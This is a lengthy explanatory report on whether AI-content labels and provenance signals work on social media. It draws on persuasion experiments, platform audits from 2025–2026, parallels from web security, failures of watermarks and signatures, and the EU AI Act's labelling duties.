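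This explanation can't account for the fake confessions, which contained no argument. The more likely cause is the continued influence effect, in which false information keeps affecting people's judgement after they learn it is false. Spearing and colleagues suggest that a correction can leave a gap in a person's understanding of events. If the witness is fake, nobody knows who drove the car, and the politician is still the only person named. If this is right, a warning should work better when it comes with another explanation, such as evidence that someone else was driving, but neither of their experiments tested this.

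These experiments don't show that the vividness of video contributes to the continued influence effect, which also occurs with written misinformation. To isolate the effect of video, researchers would have to show some people the film and give others a transcript of the same false confession, with the same warning.

A label may also fail because it gives no instruction. "AI-generated" leaves the viewer to decide whether to ignore a picture, check it or carry on as before. The stronger effect of "manipulated" on belief fits this idea, but that word is also more accusatory, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an instruction. Clearer advice may not be enough either. Spearing warned viewers that the content was probably false, and the video still influenced them. An experiment could add "look for another source before sharing" to some AI labels and leave the rest unchanged.

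### When no change is the right response

Whether a label should reduce persuasion depends on the content it is attached to. Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the errors in their messages, so participants were right not to judge the messages less accurate just because AI had written them. If the label had halved the persuasion, it would have made people discount sound information. The deepfaked confession was no evidence of what the official had done, so to the extent that viewers knew it was fake, they were wrong to still be influenced by it.

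Whether the sharing results show that a label failed depends on its purpose. Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading posts, so a label meant to limit their spread did poorly if people remained just as willing to share them, but a label meant only to inform people how an image was made could still have succeeded. Not all engagement is harmful, either. Someone may comment on a fake picture to expose it, and looking for more information is usually a good response to doubt. In the second experiment, the "edited or digitally altered" label reduced people's interest in looking for more information by 0.17 standard deviations, so they may have dismissed the post without checking it.

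A useful label would weaken false messages more than true ones, so nobody should judge it by how much it reduces persuasion overall.

Authorship can also matter when every argument is sound. Suppose a city council receives 1,000 letters supporting a new road, and one campaigner generated all of them with AI. Each letter may make a good case, but together they give a false impression of how many residents want the road. A label could correct that impression without making any single letter less persuasive. The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues could not measure this benefit because each participant read only one message.

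## How much AI content the platforms label

Researchers added the labels in the experiments on belief and persuasion, but on a real platform the creator or the platform has to add them. Rijsbosch and colleagues measured how often this happens when they audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August and September 2026.

### Fourteen labels on 43 deepfakes

At the end of August, the researchers searched each platform from new accounts using 20 keywords. Fifteen covered subjects where a fake could harm the public, such as "war", "disaster" and "migrants". The other five were about AI itself, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai". The searches returned 10,722 posts with an image or video, and three of the researchers examined a random sample of 500, 125 from each platform.

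The researchers used a broad definition of deepfakes based on EU guidelines. A post counted if its picture was generated or altered by software, looked like a real recording of something that could exist, and might seem authentic to a casual viewer with little technical knowledge. The picture didn't have to show a real person. The researchers classified a picture as generated only if they saw clear signs, such as impossible shadows or garbled lettering.

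The 400 posts from the public-harm searches included 43 deepfakes, and 14 of those (33%) had an AI label. That figure includes labels that creators added themselves, so the platforms' own detection may have caught fewer. With only 43 cases, the result is compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 47%. Each platform had only about 11 of these deepfakes on average, too few to rank the platforms.

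Across both sets of searches, the 59 deepfakes with public view counts had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers had collected posts that the platforms were recommending, so the median applies to deepfakes people are likely to see, not to the typical upload.

Labels were much more common on posts from the AI searches, where the captions already mentioned AI. Creators who mentioned AI were probably also more willing to disclose it and less likely to remove hidden signals.

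The researchers warn that these are not platform-wide rates, because the sample was small and depended on the keywords. Pairs of annotators also agreed only moderately before they discussed their differences. Five posts that the annotators couldn't identify as AI-made had an AI label, and both the annotators and the platform may have missed an unknown number of other fakes. Platforms also remove or demote some fakes, so the labelling rate measures only part of their response.

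### Test uploads from ten AI tools

On 21 September, the researchers tested the platforms' detection directly. They asked ten AI tools for a hyperrealistic image or video of a person walking down a street, posted the 17 resulting files from new accounts, and checked for labels after 24 hours. The platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%): 14 of 17 on Instagram, 10 of 17 on TikTok, 7 of 17 on X and 5 of 8 on YouTube, which accepted only the videos.

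| AI tool | Hidden signals in the files | Uploads labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Content Credentials and an invisible watermark | 7 of 7 |
| Grok | Content Credentials | 6 of 7 |
| HappyHorse | Plain metadata | 3 of 4 |
| CapCut | Content Credentials | 5 of 7 |
| Meta AI | Plain metadata | 2 of 3 |
| Runway | Content Credentials and an invisible watermark | 2 of 3 |
| OpenAI | Content Credentials, plus an invisible watermark in the image | 4 of 7 |
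| Adobe | Content Credentials | 4 of 7 |
| Luma | None | 2 of 7 |
| Kling AI | Plain metadata | 1 of 7 |

Few of the failures were due to missing signals. Even excluding Luma's files, which had only a visible watermark, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads (65%). Instagram and X labelled all of OpenAI's files, while TikTok and YouTube labelled none of the same files. X also did not label the image from Meta's generator, and YouTube did not label the video from Grok, the AI model that X uses.

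This test was easy because the files came straight from the generator and nobody had tried to remove their provenance signals. A picture that has passed through a platform is harder to recognise, because uploading strips most metadata and Content Credentials. But when the researchers downloaded their own posts, the signals that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools can read had mostly survived, which suggests that invisible watermarks withstood the platforms' processing.

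Only four of the 17 files had an invisible watermark that Google's checker could find. If someone saved one of the other 13 from X and posted it on Instagram, the picture would probably have no hidden signal. The label that TikTok writes into downloaded files, in both the metadata and a Content Credential, helps only if TikTok recognised the picture as AI-generated and the next platform reads the label.

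A surviving watermark also helps only if the next platform checks for it. TikTok and YouTube name Content Credentials among the signals they check but don't mention invisible watermarks. Instagram refers to "industry-standard" AI signals, and X doesn't say what it checks.

### Labels in the picture and labels behind a click

The four platforms word their labels differently and put them in different places. The last column gives the share of labels that viewers could see without clicking, across the full set of 10,722 posts.

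| Platform | Wording | Visible without a click |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | "AI info"; "AI creator"; "Likely made with AI" (description only) | 60% |
| TikTok | "Creator labeled as AI-generated"; "Contains AI-generated media" | 100% |
| X | "Made with AI"; "Made with Grok Imagine" | 100% |
| YouTube | "AI"; "Made with AI" (description only) | 82% |

If a third of the deepfakes on Instagram had a label and 60% of those labels were directly visible, someone just scrolling would see a label on only about one deepfake in five.

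A label's wording also affects what a viewer can learn. "AI info", for example, is even vaguer than "Made with AI". TikTok tells viewers whether the creator or the platform added the label, and Instagram explains this after a click. YouTube's description sometimes names the source of the signal, as in "Info from OpenAI". On X, clicking the label does nothing.

TikTok lets creators disclose AI in a caption instead of using its label. In *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, a report from the research group AI Forensics, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) found that these disclosures were often buried in a long list of hashtags that viewers could see only by expanding the caption. Some AI-made pictures are also marked visibly within the image. Rijsbosch and colleagues found such a mark on 31 of 141 posts, but on 14 of the 31 it was only a small Gemini symbol in the corner, which viewers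 would have to know to recognize as a sign of AI.

In August 2026, TikTok and YouTube required creators to label realistic AI content, X did not, and Instagram's rule covered video and audio but not still images. *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Instagram has since put more responsibility on creators to label both images and videos.

Many smaller platforms have no labels. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (*Governance of AI-Generated Content*, 2026) studied the published policies of 40 popular social media platforms in spring 2025 and found that just over two-thirds had rules about AI content. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, only 18 of the platforms described labelling it.

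### Earlier audits

Labelling was worse in 2025. That June, Stanusch and colleagues examined the top 30 search results for hashtags such as #health and #trump in Spain, Germany and Poland. On TikTok, about a quarter of the results contained AI imagery. Roughly half of those had a label or other disclosure, and creators had added all but one of the labels. Labels appeared on 17% of the videos that mixed AI and real footage and 53% of those made entirely with AI. On Instagram, 3 of the 13 AI posts had a label, and the website didn't display AI labels.

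By August 2026, Instagram's website showed the labels, and creators had added only 37% of the labels on TikTok and 42% on Instagram. The platforms had added most of the rest.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran upload tests like the one in September 2026. In October 2025, it reported that five platforms had labelled only 169 of its 516 AI-made posts (33%). Google and Meta often missed content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only content made with its own tool. In March 2026, Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and every platform except Instagram had improved.

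| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% |
| YouTube | About half | 63% |
| X | Not tested | 41% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

The two tests used different AI tools, and the second was small, so the modest gains on TikTok and YouTube could be due to chance or the choice of tools. Instagram's jump is too large to be due to chance, and a likely reason is that it began reading Content Credentials. IPTC, the standards body behind a common metadata format, concluded from the March results that Instagram was checking for IPTC's format but not for Content Credentials. In September, Instagram labelled pictures from several tools whose main signal was a Content Credential. IPTC also concluded that in March LinkedIn was checking for Content Credentials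 but not for IPTC's format. Pinterest read both but recognised only OpenAI's credentials, because Google's followed a different version of the C2PA standard.

If so, a platform can improve a great deal within six months by reading signals already in the files. IPTC recommends that AI companies write the information in both formats so that more platforms can find it.

The trend for misleading posts is less clear. In Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), professional fact-checkers judged whether widely viewed posts from six platforms in October 2025 were false or misleading. Only 16.5% of the misleading posts with AI-made images or video had a visible label. In one unlabeled YouTube video with 61,700 views, an AI-generated "Dr. Isabela Navarro" with a white coat and fake diplomas claimed that honey raises testosterone. A year later,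 Rijsbosch and colleagues found labels on 33% of deepfakes. Their sample included harmless deepfakes, so the difference doesn't prove that platforms now label more of the misleading posts.

### What a missing label is worth

Suppose 30 of the 100 posts in a feed are AI-made, and the platform labels 10 of them and no real photographs. Of the 90 unlabelled posts, 20 (22%) are AI-made. If the platform labels 27 of the 30 instead, only 3 of the 73 unlabelled posts (4%) are AI-made.

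In the first feed, a reader who takes "no label" to mean "real" is wrong about 20 posts. She would be wrong about 30 if she believed everything on a platform with no labels, so even poor coverage helps her a little. Poor coverage harms her if she would otherwise have been cautious but relaxes when a post has no label, which is the danger in the implied authenticity effect.

The result also depends on how much of the feed is AI-made. If a share b of all posts are AI-made and the platform labels a share c of those, the AI-made share of the unlabelled posts is b(1 − c) / (1 − bc).

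| AI-made share of the feed | A third labelled | 60% labelled | 90% labelled | 99% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 4% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 22% | 15% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 50% | 38% | 13% | 1.5% |

The bottom row may be realistic. *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a test by the video-editing company Kapwing in which 59% of the videos that TikTok recommended to a new account were "AI slop", a loose term for cheap, mass-produced AI content. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one company's test and established users get different recommendations. But the table shows that as AI content becomes more common, a platform has to label a larger share of it to keep a missing label equally reassuring.

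A missing label, like a missing credential, is almost no evidence that a post is real when platforms label little AI content. If they label 90% of it, a real post is ten times as likely as an AI-made one to have no label. To bring the AI-made share of unlabelled posts below 5%, a platform would have to label about 88% of AI content in a feed that is 30% AI-made, and about 96% in one that is 60% AI-made. The highest rate in the audits was Instagram's 82%, in a test where nobody tried to hide that the content was AI-made.

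Average coverage can also mislead. If a platform labels 90% of AI-made cat videos but only a third of AI-made war footage, its average might look high, but a missing label on a war video would still be weak evidence that the video wasn't made with AI. The audit found that 58% of AI-made or computer-rendered posts overall had a label or a visible mark in the picture, but among such posts from the public-harm searches, the share was only 20% to 50%, depending on the platform.

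Labelling every AI-made image and video would still leave most misleading posts without a label. Science Feedback found such content in 24% of the misleading posts on TikTok and 19% of those on YouTube, the highest shares of the six platforms. Some of the other misleading posts may have contained AI-written text, which the fact-checkers did not try to identify.

### Tools that add no signal

A platform that labels AI pictures automatically by reading hidden signals can't label one that never had a signal. Its coverage is the product of three shares: the share of AI pictures that leave the generator with a signal, the share of those that still have it when posted, and the share of those whose signal the platform reads. Suppose the first two are 90% and 80%, and the platform reads 65%, as in the September test. It would then label 47% of AI pictures (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.65). Even if it read every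 signal, it would label only 72%.

The first two figures are invented, because none of these audits measured what share of AI pictures in circulation started with a signal. In the September test, 15 of 17 files did, but the researchers chose widely used tools and weighted them equally. The share may grow as companies comply with the EU's marking rules, which gave older systems until December 2026. But someone who wants to deceive can choose a tool that adds no signal, or run a downloadable model and switch the marking off, so the ceiling is probably lower for deceptive pictures than for AI pictures in general.

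Platforms can exceed this ceiling by asking creators to disclose AI use, which works mainly with honest creators, or by using software that looks for traces of AI in the picture itself. YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May 2026, and the share of its posts with AI labels rose sharply for videos uploaded from July onwards. YouTube also labelled the Luma video, which had no hidden signal, though its software may only have recognised the visible watermark.

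Such software sometimes labels real footage by mistake, so YouTube lets creators remove the labels it adds unless they are based on more reliable signals. This lets creators correct errors, but it also lets dishonest creators remove correct labels from videos that had no hidden signal.

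## Faked signals and wrongly applied labels

The audits mostly looked for unlabeled AI pictures. A signal can also be present but wrong, because someone imitated it, misused a real one or applied it by mistake. Web users ran into these problems years before AI labels existed.

Anyone can draw a padlock on a web page, so a padlock was evidence of encryption only in the part of the window that the browser controls. Stebila (2010), in *Reinforcing bad behaviour*, examined the login pages of 125 popular websites in September 2009 and found that about a fifth of the sites, and 70% of the banks, displayed a picture of a lock on the page itself. On 5% of the sites, the picture appeared on a page with no encryption. These honest companies taught customers to look for the lock in a place where a fraudster could also put one.

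Two Australian banks opened their login pages in windows with no address bar. One of them advised customers to check the web address in the window's title bar, where a website's owner can write anything. Stebila checked 125 sites for a set of misleading features, and only five sites had none of them.

### A browser window drawn inside the page

A fraudster can also imitate the browser. For *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks* (2007), Jackson, Simon and colleagues built web pages containing a fake Internet Explorer window that seemed to show the real PayPal or Bank of the West site. The fake window had its own address bar, a lock that displayed certificate details when clicked, and a phishing filter that reported nothing suspicious. The researchers asked 27 people from the Seattle area to judge whether each of 12 sites was genuine.

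| Fake site | Judged genuine |
|---|---|
| Fake browser window | 63% |
| Lookalike address, no warning | 48% |
| Lookalike address, "suspicious page" warning | 11% |
| Address on the browser's blocklist | 0% |

Fake windows with a blue frame that did not match the computer's real windows fooled just as many people. Only three participants caught every fake window. Two had tried a browser feature that the fakes lacked, and the third refused to trust any pop-up.

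Before the test, one of the three groups read parts of Internet Explorer's help file, which described the green address bar for verified companies and the phishing warnings. The fake windows fooled this group more often than the control group (p = 0.042). Several members expected a warning on every phishing page, so they took its absence as a sign of safety. The same group was better at recognizing a genuine PayPal page that looked odd, which suggests the help file made people more trusting without making them better at spotting fakes. The groups were small and the researchers made many comparisons, so the harm from training is less certain than the success of the fake windows.

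Hallam-Baker, who worked for the certificate company VeriSign, doubted he would mistake a browser inside a browser, opened from an email, for a real one, though he admitted he sometimes mistook a screen capture for a browser. The participants had more reason than most people to be careful, because they knew their task was to find fakes.

### Real signs that mislead

A real sign can be as misleading as an imitation. A researcher got an Extended Validation certificate for a second company named "Stripe, Inc." The certificate was accurate, because the company did exist under that name. Hunt, who writes about web security, reported in 2018 that the issuer, Comodo, revoked it, and that GoDaddy issued the researcher another and then revoked that too. Comodo then admitted that it had been wrong to revoke the first one, apologised and offered a replacement. The researcher wanted to expose the weakness,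 but a fraudster could have filed the same papers.

A phishing site's padlock, by contrast, is accurate and misleads only people who take it as proof that the site is genuine. Some official advice encouraged that mistake. Hunt recounts how Britain's advertising regulator stopped a Barclays advertisement that told viewers a shop without a padlock could be fake. The regulator found the advertisement misleading because viewers could conclude that a shop with a padlock was genuine.

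In these cases, someone imitated a sign, someone dishonest used a real one, or people misread a true one. Each of these failures has a counterpart in AI provenance.

### A drawn badge, a flawed camera and a false caption

The person who posts a picture in a news feed controls everything inside its frame, so anyone can paste the Content Credentials icon, a small pin, into the corner. A forger could even post a fake screenshot of a news site, including the kind of panel that, in the experiment by Trattner and colleagues, raised readers' trust. This would be a simpler version of the fake browser window. A drawn badge doesn't open when clicked, but few people click. Neither Trattner's team nor Feng's tested imitation badges, so the 63% from 2007 is a rough guide at best.

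The clearest case of a valid signature on the wrong image involves a Nikon camera. In late August 2025, Nikon released an update that let its Z6 III sign photographs with Content Credentials. Adam Horshack, a photographer, soon discovered a flaw that made the camera sign pictures it had not taken. Nikon suspended the service on 5 September, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reported. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), Horshack later got a valid Nikon signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. Someone trying to deceive the public could have done the same with a fake news photograph.

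Nikon invalidated the certificates it had issued before the suspension and told owners that the credentials on their pictures could no longer prove where the pictures came from. Photographers who had done nothing wrong lost their proof too. The service was still off almost a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

People can also remove an invisible watermark from an AI picture, so that a checking tool finds nothing, or copy one onto a real photograph, so that the tool labels the photograph as AI-generated. A copied watermark is more dangerous for careful readers, because they may know that "no signal found" is weak evidence but have been told that a positive result is reliable.

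The third failure can happen without forgery, when someone posts a genuine photograph, correctly signed by the camera, with a false caption. The signature remains valid because it covers the file, not the caption. In *10 things you should know about disclosing AI content*, Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, asks the industry and the media to teach the public what such disclosures do not show.

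A camera can also sign a genuine photograph of a fake scene, such as one shown on a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* includes a check that the subject was three-dimensional, not a flat image on a display. The check would not catch a staged scene, which is also three-dimensional. As of December 2026, the service covers still photographs but not video.

### Real photographs labelled as AI

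Many wrong labels come from honest errors. In May 2024, Meta began putting "Made with AI" on posts that its systems flagged, and photographers soon found the label on their work. PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled 'Made With AI' When They're Not* (2024) shows a street scene in Istanbul that got the label after someone used an AI tool in Photoshop to remove a speck of dust. Another photographer, Peter Yan, found the label on his picture of Mount Fuji and publicly asked the head of Instagram why it was there. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, also complained, according to Mezha.Media.

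In Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, Meta reports that even minor AI edits triggered its label, which surprised many creators. The company changed the wording to "AI info" to cover content that AI had made or edited. The new label is accurate for the picture of the Istanbul street, but it applies equally to an entirely synthetic picture.

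The change of wording did not stop the errors. Qué!'s *Etiquetas de IA en Instagram* (September 2026) reported that Instagram was labelling real photographs as AI while missing synthetic ones. gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026) reported that users blamed ordinary edits, such as using the background remover in Canva, a design program. We can't tell from complaints how common such errors are, but where AI pictures are rare, even a low error rate can make a large share of the labels wrong. Suppose a platform labels 60% of AI pictures and, by mistake, 2% of real ones. If 300 of 1,000 pictures were AI-made, it would apply 180 correct labels and 14 wrong ones, so 7% of labels would be wrong. If only 50 were AI-made, as might be true of press photography, it would apply 30 correct labels and 19 wrong ones, so 39% would be wrong.

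Wrong detections are also becoming more harmful to photographers. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 Meta announced it would limit the reach of realistic AI content whose creators had not disclosed it. Creators can recover their reach by declaring that they used AI or by asking for a review if they think Meta made a mistake. Minimal edits are exempt. But if the software wrongly flags a genuine news photograph as AI-generated, the photographer may have to either wait for the review while the news goes stale or accept a false label to be seen at once.

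Viewers are unlikely to correct these errors themselves. Horne and Nevo (2025), in *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong*, put misplaced warnings on news headlines in three experiments with 1,313 people. Participants relied on the warnings when deciding which news to trust, even when the warnings were wrong. Horne and Nevo think people reasonably learned to trust warnings because most of the ones they had seen were written by humans and were correct, and now extend that trust to systems that make more mistakes. People may rely less on an AI label, since it makes a weaker claim than a warning of falsehood, but they usually can't tell by looking that either kind is wrong.

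If that explanation is right, people should rely on labels less as they see more errors. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) suggests that experience with warning labels may affect whether people accept later ones, just as people lose faith in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. It adds that researchers have rarely studied this for warning labels. Wrong labels could therefore mislead people at first and later make them doubt correct labels.

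Horne and Nevo conclude that choosing carefully what to label matters more than trying to label all false content. Google reached a similar view of AI labels, according to Partnership on AI's *How Google’s research informed its approach to direct disclosure*. The company recommends prominent labels where deceptive content is likely to do harm, but warns that a plain "AI or not" label can sometimes make it harder for people to judge what to trust.

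### The liar's dividend

A politician filmed taking a bribe can falsely claim the video is a deepfake. This defence becomes more believable as the public hears more about deepfakes. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend.

When Clark and Lewandowsky reminded people that deepfakes exist, fewer of them relied on the fake confession that followed. The reminder contained no information about that particular video, so it might also have reduced belief in a real confession. This is a guess, because the experiments did not include a real confession.

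General suspicion is a poor defence when most videos are real. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* sets out a simple model of the problem, which starts from how likely a video is to be fake (π) and how often a viewer correctly recognises fake videos (f) and real ones (r). The chance that a video she rejects is really fake is then

πf / (πf + (1 − π)(1 − r))

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 videos are fake, and that a viewer rejects 80% of the fakes and 10% of the real ones. She rejects 40 fakes and 95 real videos, so about 30% of her rejections are correct. If repeated warnings make her reject 90% of the fakes and 30% of the real videos, she catches five more fakes but rejects 190 more real videos, and about 14% of her rejections are correct. Someone who falsely claims that a real video is fake could benefit from this increased distrust.

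Someone who denies that a genuine video is real can use provenance signals to make the denial more specific. He can ask why the video has no Content Credentials, although most genuine videos have none. He can point to an AI label that the platform applied because someone sharpened the picture, or copy a watermark onto the footage and ask journalists to test for it. Someone photographed with a Nikon Z6 III in early September 2025 could truthfully say that the picture's credential was invalid. Feng and colleagues found that a notice of an invalid credential lowered trust even in honest posts.

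Signals can also make it harder to dismiss a real picture as AI-generated. A photographer who still has the signed original can show when her camera took it and that nobody has changed it since. Anyone the picture incriminates then has to claim that the camera was faulty or the scene was staged, which is harder to defend than saying "it's AI". But this helps only people whose cameras sign their pictures, which ordinary phones usually don't do. If credentials became common among professionals first, footage from bystanders could become easier to dismiss.

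### Revocation, trust lists and display

C2PA's supporters have three main replies to these problems. A maker can revoke a misused certificate. Apps can accept signatures only from signers on a trust list. They can also display the result of the signature check outside the content area, where the poster can't draw a fake one.

| Failure | Revocation | Trust list | Display outside the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
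| Imitation badge | No help | No help | Helps viewers who know where the real badge belongs |
| Real signature in dishonest hands | Helps after discovery, if software checks for it | Keeps out unapproved signers, but not a flawed camera from an approved maker | No help |
| True signature, false caption | No help | No help | Helps if the record contradicts the caption |

When Jackson and colleagues ran their test, browsers already displayed their signs outside the page, but the fake windows still fooled most people. Content Credentials are easier to fake because C2PA lets each app choose its own icon or use plain text. A viewer who uses four apps may have to remember four places to look, so a badge drawn into a picture only has to look plausible. Using the same place and design in every app would help, but honest companies may still copy the official sign into their own pictures as decoration,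 as the banks in Stebila's study did.

Revocation only partly worked in the Nikon case. Horshack's fake pictures failed when a checking tool looked up whether Nikon had revoked the certificate, but the tools did not look this up by default. heise's *Photo news* noted that other checking sites still accepted the fakes. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could, and he asked the developers of one widely used tool to change the default. This weakness can be fixed, because a program can do the lookup without involving the viewer.

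Delay is harder to fix. About three weeks after releasing the update, Nikon told customers that it was invalidating their certificates. By then, a fake flood picture would have done most of its harm. Browser makers can act faster because they don't have to wait for a certificate's issuer. In an example from Hunt, Chrome was warning users about a fake Spotify page within about 18 hours of the fraudster getting a certificate. Platforms could similarly stop displaying credentials from a camera model as soon as someone proves a flaw, though this would also hide honest photographers' credentials for a while.

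A trust list stops a forger from inventing a certificate in Nikon's name, which would otherwise be the easiest attack. It is less useful against misleading names, because someone has to decide who belongs on the list. Many local newspapers are called *The Herald*, and a new website could lawfully register the same name. Comodo's apology over "Stripe, Inc." shows how awkward it is to remove a signer whose documents are valid.

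None of these defences can correct a false caption, though the record can expose old footage passed off as new, such as the mine video. It would not have exposed the caption that blamed HAARP for the Nepal landslide, because its correct date and place would have matched the caption, and a camera can't record what caused a landslide.

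## Who should do the checking

Checking 100 posts a day for ten seconds each takes nearly 17 minutes a day, or about 101 hours a year. Advice on spotting fakes rarely mentions how long checking takes. Herley (2009), a researcher at Microsoft, made a similar complaint about web security advice in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*. He argued that people who ignore such advice are often being rational, because everyone has to make the effort every day while few people ever suffer the harm.

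In one example, Herley used an estimate that 0.37% of users fell for phishing each year and assumed that each victim lost ten hours clearing up. Averaged over all users, that is 2.2 minutes a year, or 0.36 seconds a day. Even advice that ended phishing would waste more time than it saved if following it took longer than that. Someone who spent a minute a day reading web addresses would lose 164 times as much time as the average user lost to phishing. Counting money changes little, since Herley put American phishing losses at 33 cents a year per internet user and found that banks absorbed nearly all of them.

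The calculation has weak points. It values scattered seconds at the same rate as working time, and it counts victims' time but not their distress. It also assumes people put in the same effort every day, although they can choose when to be careful. Herley wanted the people who give security advice to find out how often each harm occurs, drop outdated advice and aim the rest at those most at risk. He did not tell anyone to ignore security advice.

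### The price of avoiding one deception

Suppose that one of the reader's 100 daily posts would deceive her, and that each post takes 10 seconds to check. If checking always exposed the fake, she would spend 1,000 seconds to avoid one false belief. If her tool recognised only 40% of such fakes, she would spend 42 minutes on average for each false belief avoided. She might gladly spend that long before giving money to a relief fund, but not to find out that a story about a giant octopus discovered off Bali is false. If she checked only the one post a day that she was about to share or act on, she would spend about an hour a year.

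However, her own loss is only part of the harm. If she shares a fake picture of a collapsed bridge, other people may take a detour or stay at home. Checking can therefore be worth more to society than to the person doing it, and people will do too little of it even if they all judge correctly whether it is worth their own effort.

One check can also serve many people. The median deepfake in the September 2026 audit had 160,000 views. Ten seconds of checking per view would add up to 444 hours, whereas a fact-checker might need two. This saves time only if the fact-checker's answer reaches the viewers, which usually depends on the platform.

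### Public logs that a few people read

Web security already has a system in which a few people check certificates for everyone. It grew out of a 2011 attack in which an intruder obtained a valid certificate for Google's domains from DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. Someone then used it to intercept the connections of users in Iran. Most browsers accepted the certificate because an authority they trusted had signed it. Chrome, which had a built-in list of the keys Google's sites should use, showed a warning, which a user in Iran reported on a Google help forum. Browser makers then blocked DigiNotar's certificates for everybody. Two years earlier, Herley had found no evidence that certificate warnings had ever protected a user from harm.

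Google engineers developed Certificate Transparency so that such discoveries would depend less on luck. A certificate authority sends each new certificate to public logs, and each log returns a signed promise to publish it. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack these promises. Each log computes a hash over all its entries, so anyone who compares hashes can tell if the log's operator has deleted or altered an old entry. A domain's owner can run a program that watches the logs and sends an alert when a certificate for that domain appears. In 2015, Google used the logs to discover, without any action by ordinary users, that the certificate authority Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had never requested.

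A log of the certificates that sign Content Credentials could help in the same way, because a newspaper could watch it for certificates that strangers had obtained in its name. The log would not have exposed the flawed Nikon camera, whose certificate was genuine, and it can't expose a false caption. Certificate logs work well partly because a domain's owner knows at once whether she ordered a certificate and has a strong reason to care. A flood has no equivalent owner to check pictures of it, so someone has to pay fact-checkers, who take longer to reach an answer.

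### What each party can see and do

| Party | What it can see | Cost of checking | Main weakness | Who can hold it to account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | The post, and sometimes the real place or person | Seconds, repeated by every viewer | Most don't look | Nobody |
| People who post | How they made or found the picture | Seconds per post | Deceivers stay silent | Platforms, and regulators if the use is professional |
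| AI developers | That their own tool made the file | Engineering work, then very little per file | Other tools add no mark, and handling can destroy marks | Regulators |
| Platforms | The file, caption, account and spread | Large systems and staff, but little per post | Errors on a large scale, and income from popular posts | Regulators, and users who appeal |
| Publishers | Their sources, and often the photographer | Minutes or hours per picture | They check only a small share of what people see | Readers, press regulators and courts |
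| The state | Company records that it can demand | Public money | Slow, and may want to suppress criticism | Courts and voters |

AI developers have the easiest task, because software can mark every file as it is made. But a developer can't know whether somebody will later present a picture as news. Developers could at least spare people from guessing which company's checker to use. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026), Google's head of government affairs in the EU, names Apple, NVIDIA and OpenAI among the AI companies that Google is working with on transparency.

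The person who posts a picture often knows more about it than any detector could find out, and ticking a box to disclose AI use takes a moment. But creators have an incentive not to disclose, because those who do can lose likes that they would have kept by hiding it.

Only the platform sees the file, its caption and its spread together, so it can notice, for example, that one account has posted "live" footage from three distant disasters in a week. But it also makes many mistakes. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) cites an analysis of COVID-19 warnings on TikTok in which 37.3% of the videos examined were harmless but had a warning, while 7.7% contained harmful or misleading information and had none.

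Publishers and fact-checkers can make checks that go beyond any provenance signal, such as phoning the photographer or someone in the valley. Occasionally a reader can also spot a fake because she lives in the town and knows it has no such bridge. A report button lets her pass this on, much as alert employees protected their colleagues from phishing. But Sekwenz warns that users may be unable to recognise AI content reliably, and that some may make false deepfake allegations on purpose.

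Only a state can compel the other parties to do their share. It is a poor judge of individual pictures, though, because a government with the authority to declare footage fake might use it against a genuine video of police violence. A government has less opportunity for this abuse if it instead sets duties for companies and inspects whether they meet them.

### How EU law divides the work

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required AI developers to put machine-readable marks on generated images, video, sound and text. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026).

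Developers must also give people who may come across the content a way to detect the marks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), developers should use public standards for detection, ideally with software that runs on the reader's own device. Until such standards exist, developers can use their own tools if these work with other companies' tools. The text detectors from OpenAI and Anthropic seem to conflict with this guidance because only approved organisations can use them. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

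The Act also requires that people get this information no later than their first exposure to the content. For hidden marks, the European Commission interprets "first exposure" as the moment someone decides to verify a file and opens the detection tool. On that reading, only people who choose to check get the information directly from hidden marks.

The Act requires deployers, meaning people and organisations that use AI professionally, to label deepfakes visibly. Viewers must be able to see or hear the label without a tool or any special action, so a label hidden in a menu does not count. The Commission counts pictures of things that could plausibly exist as deepfakes, so a believable picture of a flooded town qualifies even if the town is invented, but a picture of a dragon does not.

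Personal use is exempt from the labelling duty. The Commission's examples include people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. Someone in the EU who posted the fake pictures of the Nepal flood to attract sympathy would probably have had no duty to label them. If that person regularly earned money from such posts, the exemption would not apply.

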